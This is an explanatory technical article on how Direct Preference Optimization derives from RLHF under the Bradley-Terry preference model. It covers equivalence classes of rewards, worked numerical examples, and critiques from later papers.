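# Which preference models allow a policy to be trained without a reward model: the Bradley-Terry assumption and its limits

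## Background: learning from comparisons

Preference learning, for language models, means training on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers turn the judgements into a numerical reward and then train the language model to earn a high one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to work in economics, philosophy and optimal control. Newer methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate reward. This shortcut assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for tournaments and similar contests long before it was applied to text.

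### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt x is the text a language model receives, such as a question or an article with a request to summarise it. A response y is the text the model generates in return. The model generates the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the response gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). A language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt is called a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

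Calculating π(y|x) for a given response takes little compute, but enumerating all possible responses to a prompt is infeasible because their number grows exponentially with length.

Before preference training, developers train the model on a very large body of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. It can answer questions, but its answers vary in quality, and improving them with more examples requires someone to write those examples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the field moved to preferences because relative judgements of answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

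### Why people compare instead of scoring

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, typically both sampled from the reference policy, and picks the better one. Each comparison gives a triple (x, y_w, y_l) containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, where w and l stand for "winner" and "loser".

Annotators asked to score responses out of ten do not share a scale. One person's seven is another's five, and the same person may grade more harshly after reading a run of good answers. A comparison avoids this problem because an annotator who is strict with both responses can still say which is better.

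A comparison records which response an annotator preferred, but not by how much. Choosing a correct proof over a wrong one is recorded in the same way as choosing one decent poem over another. The size of the difference has to be inferred from how consistently annotators choose. People disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier choices, so each pair has a preference probability p(y≻y'|x), the chance that an annotator prefers y to y' for prompt x. If nearly everyone picks the correct proof but the votes on the poems split evenly, that is evidence that the gap in quality is larger between the proofs than between the poems. Estimating the size of these gaps requires a rule that connects preference probabilities to scores.

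### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual rule gives each response a reward r(x,y), a single number, and makes the preference probability a function of the difference between two rewards:

p(y≻y'|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero.

| Reward gap | Probability of preferring the higher-reward response | Odds |
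| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 55 to 1 |

Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Inverting the formula gives the reward difference as the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where log means the natural logarithm throughout. If 88 of 100 annotators choose one response over another, the estimated difference is log(88/12), or about 2.

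*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) dates the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, who called the scores *Spielstärken*, "playing strengths". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. In its older form, each competitor i has a positive strength γ_i and beats competitor j with probability γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the logistic formula above.

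In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the relative likelihood of choosing one object over another does not depend on what else is on offer. If each object's strength is the probability that a person would choose it from the full set, the axiom implies that the ratio of two objects' strengths equals the ratio of their choice probabilities when only those two are available, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

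The axiom is restrictive, as the standard counterexample shows. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its paint. The axiom requires the car and the red bus to stay equally likely, so if the commuter treats the two buses alike, the probability of driving falls from a half to a third, although nothing about the car has changed. Fang and colleagues note that critics often call the axiom too restrictive, but that people keep using it because it makes the mathematics tractable.

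The model can also be interpreted as describing noisy judgments, and this interpretation is the most useful for assessing whether it fits human annotators. Suppose every response has a fixed utility u. On each occasion, the annotator perceives u + ε, where ε is a random error, independent for each response, and picks the response that seems better. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve used to model the largest value in a sample), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. The probability that y seems better than y' is then exactly σ(u − u'), where u and u' are their utilities. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which has a slightly different S-curve.

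Under this reading, the formula assumes that a response's utility is the same whichever response it is compared with, and that the errors have the same spread for every response. Suppose two long legal memos differ in quality but are so hard to judge that annotators choose between them almost at random. A Bradley-Terry model has no separate term for difficulty, so it can only represent the near-random votes as a small difference in quality.

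The Bradley-Terry model still has an advantage as a default. Fang and colleagues cite a result that, among all sets of pairwise probabilities that match a given average score for each item, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the greatest total entropy. Roughly, they add the least structure beyond those averages. Fang and colleagues compare the model's role to that of the Gaussian distribution elsewhere in statistics.

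### Fitting the reward

RLHF has two stages after the reference policy is in place (many descriptions count three because they include supervised fine-tuning). The first of these two stages fits a reward model to the comparisons.

A tournament statistician can estimate one number per player because there are few players and each plays many games. But almost every response is new, and annotators usually judge a given pair of responses only once. Developers therefore train a neural network r_φ, with adjustable parameters φ, that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common construction, which adds a final layer with a single output to a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Because all prompts and responses share the same network, it can score a prompt and response that no annotator has seen.

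The fitting method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a recorded choice is σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l)), so training minimises the average of

−log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l))

over the dataset. If the network puts the annotator's choice 2 units ahead, this loss is 0.13. If it puts the choice 2 units behind, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores in the other direction. This is ordinary binary classification, with the reward difference as the classifier's input.

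### Training the policy against the reward

The second stage looks for a policy that earns high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(x,y)] is the average reward when prompts come from a dataset and responses come from the policy π. The other term is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and for a single prompt it is

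KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable training has made them. The training objective also averages this over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. A policy that drops responses making up half of the reference policy's probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. A policy that gives any probability to a response with zero probability under π_ref has an infinite divergence. Narrowing the range of answers therefore adds fairly little to the divergence, while producing answers that the reference policy would almost never give adds a lot.

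The coefficient β determines how strongly the objective penalises departure from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.2. The policy that maximises the objective gives A a probability of 0.22 when β = 10, 0.40 when β = 1, and above 0.999 when β = 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a policy that moves away from the reference. First, the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it saw in training, and the penalty keeps the policy near that text. Second, the penalty preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. Their survey also describes reward overoptimisation, in which the policy's score on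 the fitted reward keeps climbing as it moves away from the reference, while its true quality rises for a time and then falls.

This stage takes the most compute. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the reward of a sampled response with respect to the policy's parameters. Developers usually turn to a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, adjusts the policy and repeats. Rafailov and colleagues call the whole procedure complex and often unstable, and it involves training more than one language model.

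### What "reward-free" means

DPO replaces both stages with a single loss on the comparisons and trains only the policy. Raheja and Pochhi call this "reward-free optimization". Here, a method is reward-free if nobody fits a separate reward model for it. The trained policy may still contain an implicit reward, which can be calculated from the policy's own probabilities. The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this implicit reward. Other methods use no underlying score at all, and they need a different notion of what the best policy is.

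Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools and most "aligned" open models had only had supervised fine-tuning. It took until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the biggest effect of DPO and similar methods is to lower the barrier to entry, since they need less computing power and are easier to implement.

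Methods such as DPO are no longer central to the most advanced training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists a DPO stage in three models with published weights: Llama 3 (July 2024), Tülu 3 (November 2024) and Olmo 3 (December 2025). In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers follows the DPO stage. By mid-2026 large-scale reinforcement learning dominated, and many developers were training specialist models and then distilling them into one. The survey's outlines of 2026 recipes mention no DPO stage, but they are short, and the specialists behind one of the models, MiMo Flash v2, came from what Lambert and Timbers call "older style" recipes, which could well include one.

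Llama 3's developers trained a reward model and used it to filter sampled responses for supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO. The DPO step was reward-free even though the pipeline as a whole was not.

A developer can compute the DPO loss and train a policy on any list of comparisons, even if the annotators' choices are nothing like what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Whether training without a reward model produces the policy that the two-stage method aims for depends on the annotators' preferences.

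## How the reward model drops out

For any reward and any reference policy, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work, solved it for the reward, and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model. This gives a preference probability written in terms of policies alone. Each step needs an assumption, and some of these assumptions hold better than others for real language models.

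### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective can be written as one sum:

Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ] )

The sum now looks like a KL divergence between π and a set of weights, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). The weights do not add up to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Their total is the partition function:

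Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing every weight by Z(x) gives a policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Optimal probability |
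| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 |

The weights add up to Z = 1.733. The optimal policy scores log Z, or 0.550, on the objective. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.300. Putting all the probability on A scores only 0.307, because the penalty of log 2 cancels most of the extra reward.

The argument assumes that π is the exact optimum among all possible distributions over responses, not a policy that training has brought close to it.

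### Why nobody can compute Z(x) for text

Z(x) is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses. For text, the sum runs over every possible response, and each one would need its own reward. The Olmo 3 models have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (Kasy, 2027, *Foundations of machine learning*), which gives about 10^500 possible sequences of 100 tokens.

Z(x) is hard to estimate by sampling. It is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, and the exponential makes this average depend on very rare responses. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) worked out the case where rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, a typical value. A usable estimate in this case takes about e^100 samples per prompt, which is more than 10^40. The responses that dominate the average have rewards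 about ten standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic sample contains one.

Reinforcement learning does not need Z(x), because Z(x) is constant for a given x and so does not change which policy is best. But a developer fitting the formula for π* directly has to account for Z(x).

One way is to choose a reward for which Z(x) is known. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, and training can use single responses. The method still requires a reward for each response, from a reward model or another source such as software tests, so it does not help someone who has only comparisons.

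### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term depends on how much more probable the response is under the optimal policy than under the reference policy. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example, the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1.569, 0.577 and 0.212. The logarithms of these factors are 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. Adding log Z, which is 0.550, to each gives the original rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

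This step assumes that the reference policy has full support, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability. Otherwise the ratio is undefined for some responses. Language models normally satisfy this assumption in theory, because the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into token probabilities never produces an exact zero, although many of the probabilities are tiny.

The optimal policy also has to give every response a positive probability. The KL penalty guarantees this, but some other penalties do not. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, considered penalties of the form Σ_y π_ref f(π/π_ref), where f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. If every response has positive probability at the optimum, then r − β f′(π/π_ref) has the same value for all responses to a prompt, and this value can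 cancel just as β log Z(x) does. For a smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, they prove that the method works exactly when that limit is −∞. Otherwise, the optimal policy can give poor responses zero probability. Any sufficiently low reward would produce the same zero, so the reward cannot be recovered from the policy.

### The cancellation

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting the expression for y' from the expression for y gives

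r(x,y) − r(x,y') = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π*(y'|x) / π_ref(y'|x) )

The term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards, so it cancels in their difference. The preference probability p(y≻y'|x) is the logistic function of the right-hand side, which contains two policies but no reward.

In the example, someone who knows only the two policies can recover the reward gap between A and B, without using Z or the probability of C. The optimal policy favours A over B by a log-ratio of log(0.784/0.173), or 1.51. The reference policy already favoured A by log(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. The difference is 1, which is the true gap, so annotators prefer A to B with probability σ(1), or about 73%.

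This step requires two more assumptions, the first being that both responses answer the same prompt. A second prompt with the same reference probabilities but rewards of 3, 2 and 1 has the same optimal policy, with probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The reward gap computed from the policies is therefore 0 between the best responses to the two prompts, although the true gap is 2, the difference between the two values of log Z.

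The second is that the preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If annotators chose more consistently when both responses were good, the probability would also depend on the level of the rewards, and log Z(x) would stay in the formula.

The same equation shows where the optimal policy ends up:

log( π*(y|x) / π*(y'|x) ) = log( π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y'|x) ) + ( r(x,y) − r(x,y') ) / β

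The optimal policy raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, but the worse response can remain more likely if the reference policy strongly favoured it. If the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.01 and the worse one 0.2, then with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the worse response is still about 7 times as likely as the better one. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the better response about 1,100 times as likely as the worse one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude from such cases that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal policy favours the responses people prefer.

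That conclusion seems too strong. The cancellation is an identity, so it holds whichever response is more likely, and two-stage RLHF has the same optimal policy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. DPO does push the policy's advantage over the reference ever higher, as they describe, if every label counts as certain. But if annotators' choices follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, that advantage has a finite optimum, the same as in RLHF. Their result does show that a developer who wants the preferred response to be the more likely one needs a small enough β or a better reference policy with either method.

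### The loss

The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the policy being trained, π_θ, in its place and chooses the parameters θ by maximum likelihood. The loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the reward model's classification loss with the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of r_φ. Any Bradley-Terry reward can be written in this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. A similar substitution works for rankings of several responses.

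The formula for the optimal policy can be applied to a half-trained policy because any policy with full support is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Training changes the policy and this reward together until the reward fits the comparisons, so no later stage is needed to optimise the policy.

Each comparison requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of two responses under two models. Training does not require sampling new text. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists two models in memory for DPO, compared with four for classic RLHF.

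### What a training step does

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−β σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so the term in brackets raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front weights each comparison by the probability, under the current implicit reward, of the choice the annotator did not make. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. Training therefore gives more weight to the comparisons that the policy gets wrong.

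The weight also stops the gap at the right size. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, the pulls in each direction balance when the implicit gap reaches 1. The comparisons that A wins make up 73% of the data and have a weight of 0.27, while those that B wins make up 27% and have a weight of 0.73. Datasets usually hold only one judgement per pair, so no opposing judgement balances the pull, and only the other comparisons, early stopping or the limits of the network keep the gap from growing.

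Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that keeps lowering it at full strength can ruin the model.

The loss depends on the contrast between two responses, so neither has to be excellent. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models of that name, found that further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse. But pairing those traces with even poorer responses and running DPO on the pairs gave a useful training signal.

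### What the comparisons leave open

Preferred responses often become less likely during DPO training, even though the gradient formula suggests they should become more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses dropped sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data. One suspected cause is that the two responses are often similar, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

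This can happen because the loss constrains only the gap. In the three-response example, suppose annotators compare A with B and never see C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.078, 0.017 and 0.904 has the same ratio of A to B as the optimal policy, and therefore the same loss, even though it produces C, the worst response, about 90% of the time. This policy is optimal for a different reward that rates C above A, and no comparison in the dataset rules out that reward. Real datasets usually contain only two of the many possible responses to a prompt.

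Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises departures from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every response in the dataset, the best policy for this objective gives each response in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. A low DPO loss therefore does not mean that the policy has stayed near the reference on responses outside the dataset.

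A separately trained reward model has no information about C either. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it samples the policy's own responses and applies the KL penalty to them. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, but the RLHF objective rules it out because the KL penalty would be infinite. If the third response's reference probability were tiny but positive, the policy would be optimal for some reward, and the case would differ from the one with A, B and C only in degree.

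Comparing every pair is still not enough if the network cannot represent the optimal policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest fit to the preference probabilities that the network can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the paper's example, a policy with one adjustable parameter θ chooses among three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1 and probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Fitting them raises θ, which makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Maximising the true reward with the same policy would lower θ.

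A language model with billions of parameters is much more flexible than this, so the example proves that the failure can happen but not that it is common. However, Gopalan and colleagues report that a loss modified to correct the problem consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

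The first task was to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, using GPT-2-large. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs of various methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It did better than PPO even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so DPO did better because it optimised that objective more effectively.

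The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

For the third task, single-turn dialogue, the researchers used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO roughly matched a compute-intensive method that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO was weak here because the researchers used a publicly available PPO model and could not find a setting in which it beat the base model.

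Xu and colleagues reversed the earlier ranking of DPO and PPO by tuning PPO more carefully, using large batches and a slowly updated reference policy among other changes. PPO then beat DPO in all their experiments, which covered dialogue and code generation with models of up to 34 billion parameters.

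## Rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent shift

The term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. Any function f(x) of the prompt alone would cancel too, so the rewards r(x,y) and r(x,y) + f(x) fit any set of comparisons equally well, and comparisons can never determine a reward completely. DPO can still find the right policy because adding f(x) does not change the optimal policy either.

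### The equivalence relation

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards r and r′ equivalent if

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)

for some function f of the prompt. This relation sorts all possible rewards into separate equivalence classes, and two rewards belong to the same class exactly when they differ by a prompt-dependent shift. For a prompt with three responses, the rewards (1, 0, −1) and (3, 2, 1) are in the same class. The reward (2, 0, −2) is in a different one, because its gaps are twice as large.

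Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, since f(x) drops out of the difference:

σ(r′(x,y) − r′(x,y')) = σ(r(x,y) + f(x) − r(x,y') − f(x)) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))

Conversely, two rewards that give the same preference probability for every pair of responses differ only by a prompt-dependent shift. The logistic function is one-to-one, so equal probabilities imply equal reward gaps, and if the gaps are equal, the two rewards differ by the same amount on every response to a given prompt.

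Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy. Under r′, the weight of each response is

π_ref(y|x) exp(r′(x,y)/β) = exp(f(x)/β) · π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every weight, and so their total, by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are divided by the total. The shift also adds the same amount to the RLHF objective for every policy, namely the average of f(x) over prompts, so the optimal policy stays the same. The converse holds too. If two rewards share an optimal policy, the first term of r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x) is the same for both, so they can differ only in the second term, which depends only on the prompt.

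Rafailov and colleagues state the two forward results as lemmas and prove them for rankings of several responses as well as for pairs. Together with their converses, these lemmas explain why DPO can work, because a prompt-dependent shift is the only part of the reward that comparisons cannot determine and also the only part that does not affect the optimal policy.

### Every class contains exactly one implicit reward

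DPO searches over policies, and each policy π defines an implicit reward β log(π/π_ref). Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, then every equivalence class contains a reward of this form. Under these conditions, restricting rewards to this form adds no assumptions about preferences beyond those of the Bradley-Terry model.

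To prove it, take any reward r in the class, let π_r be its optimal policy, and subtract β log Z(x):

r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The left-hand side is r shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so it is in the same class as r. The right-hand side has the required form.

Each class contains only one implicit reward. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differ by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the policies are identical.

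In the earlier three-response example, adding 2 to each reward would raise log Z from 0.550 to 2.550, so subtracting log Z from the rewards would give the same three implicit rewards. DPO in effect uses the reward in each class for which Z(x) = 1. It doesn't need to compute Z(x) because a language model's probabilities already add up to one.

### What the comparisons leave to convention

Setting Z(x) to 1 fixes the level of the implicit reward. A response has an implicit reward of zero if training left its probability unchanged. The average implicit reward over responses from the reference policy is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive and equals −0.25 in the example. These values don't measure how good the responses are in absolute terms.

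Developers who fit a separate reward model set the level of the rewards in other ways. Rafailov and colleagues mention shifting rewards so that they average zero, and subtracting the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt. The level doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can strongly affect reinforcement learning. If every reward is close to 100, each update strongly raises the probability of the sampled response, and the useful signal appears only after many of these increases have cancelled out. Subtracting a suitable baseline reduces this noise.

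Reward levels also cause problems when they are compared across prompts. Suppose a developer filters a training set by discarding every response with a fitted reward below 2. Adding 3 to the reward of every answer to a cooking question would not change the reward model's loss, but it would let many more cooking answers through the filter. The levels that a trained reward model assigns to cooking and chemistry answers come from the network's starting weights and the way it generalises, and pairwise comparisons within a prompt cannot check them.

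The scale of the reward is different, because doubling every reward changes the preference probabilities. The logistic function therefore sets the unit, and β sets how far the policy moves per unit. For two responses with preference probability p,

[ π*(y|x) / π*(y'|x) ] / [ π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y'|x) ] = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

If 73% of annotators prefer y, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of y against y' by 2.7, while training with β = 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Halving the unit of reward doubles every reward, so β must also double to give the same policy. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference only if the logistic link is correct and its scale is known.

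### Comparisons that do not connect the responses

The one-to-one match between preference probabilities and policies assumes that the preference probability is known for every pair of responses, but fewer pairs can be enough. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the two measured gaps. In general, the comparisons determine every gap if chains of compared pairs link every response to every other.

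If they do not, each connected group can shift separately. Suppose a prompt has four responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.25, and β = 1. Annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. Two different rewards then fit equally well:

| Response | Reward 1 | Optimal probability | Reward 2 | Optimal probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
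| A | 1 | 0.366 | 1 | 0.035 |
| B | 0 | 0.134 | 0 | 0.013 |
| C | 1 | 0.366 | 4 | 0.696 |
| D | 0 | 0.134 | 3 | 0.256 |

Under both rewards, 73% of annotators would prefer A to B and 73% would prefer C to D. Yet the optimal policy produces A or B half the time under Reward 1 and about 5% of the time under Reward 2. Comparing B with C would distinguish the two rewards, since 73% of annotators would prefer C under Reward 1 and 98% under Reward 2.

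Yang and colleagues require a connected comparison graph. They need it only to show that policies whose probability ratios match on the compared pairs are identical, and they expect datasets with reasonable coverage to satisfy it, which seems optimistic. Their condition applies to the pairs in the dataset, so a prompt with a single pair satisfies it trivially, but the policy also assigns probability to every response that nobody compared. Connecting n responses takes at least n − 1 comparisons, which is infeasible for all possible text responses. In practice, the network has to link compared and uncompared responses through the parameters it uses for all of them.

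*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) describes the same problem in terms of probabilities. Multiplying π_θ(y_w|x) and π_θ(y_l|x) by the same factor M changes both implicit rewards by β log M, so their difference and the DPO loss stay the same. The uniqueness proof above does not prevent this, because M multiplies the probabilities of only two responses, and those of the others can change to keep the total at 1. The earlier policy that produced the worst response, C, about 90% of the time is the optimal policy with the probabilities of A and B multiplied by M = 0.1.

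Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty fails in such cases. The DPO loss keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near the reference policy's ratio, but it does not keep the probabilities themselves near the reference. Their alternative, Maximum Preference Optimization, has a preference term that rewards a high value of

π_θ(y_w|x) / ( π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x) )

The factor M cancels here as well, so this term alone has the same problem. A second term raises the likelihood of the examples used to train the reference policy, and an optional third term does the same for pretraining text. These terms penalize moving probability to unrelated responses, because that would make the examples less likely.

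However, this method no longer matches RLHF. If 51% of annotators prefer one response, the preference term is highest when the policy never produces the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, that majority would barely change the policy's odds of producing one response over the other.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) respond to the lack of a unique solution by changing the preference model, in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*. They point out that the DPO loss can have many minimisers, of which only one has an implicit reward equal to the true reward plus a shift. An energy-based model gives each option a number called its energy and makes low-energy options more probable. With the negative of the reward as the energy, the probability of a response is

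exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_y' exp(r(x,y'))

where the sum covers all possible responses. The logarithm of the ratio between any two of these probabilities is the gap between the two rewards. If the probabilities are known, every gap is therefore known, and no group of responses can shift separately.

The sum is as hard to compute as Z(x), so Hong and colleagues approximate it with a loss called Energy Preference Alignment. The loss compares each preferred response with one or more strong alternatives, such as the rejected response, and with many weak ones that need no extra annotation. They report better benchmark results than DPO. However, the energy-based model makes a stronger assumption about the data. It in effect treats the annotator as having judged the preferred response against every other possible response, when they compared it with only one.

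### Whether the reference policy has to agree with annotators

Yang and colleagues' condition for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent, that the optimal policy favours the responses people prefer, amounts to an inequality for every pair in the dataset:

log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) / β

Neither the lemmas nor Theorem 1 needs this, since they hold for any reference policy with full support.

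The proof assumes that annotators choose in Bradley-Terry proportions when it shows that the condition is sufficient, but that each pair has a single recorded winner when it shows that the condition is necessary. With single-winner labels, DPO has no finite optimum whether or not the inequality holds, and neither does a reward model trained on them.

Yang and colleagues found that the inequality failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset derived from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated responses, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. They treat this as evidence that DPO often optimises something different from RLHF, but the failure rate probably reflects chance. The reference policy's log-ratio had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a difference in length can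 easily change the log-ratio by tens. When the log-ratio varies this much, its sign has little to do with quality, and the inequality would fail for roughly half the pairs by chance.

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a high log-ratio between preferred and rejected responses. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a margin subtracted inside the logistic function:

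γ ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

where γ sets the strength of the new term. The policy has to beat the reference by more than the annotators' preferences imply, so its implicit reward generally lies outside the equivalence class of the true reward. For long responses the inverse probabilities are astronomically large, so a usable version needs some rescaling.

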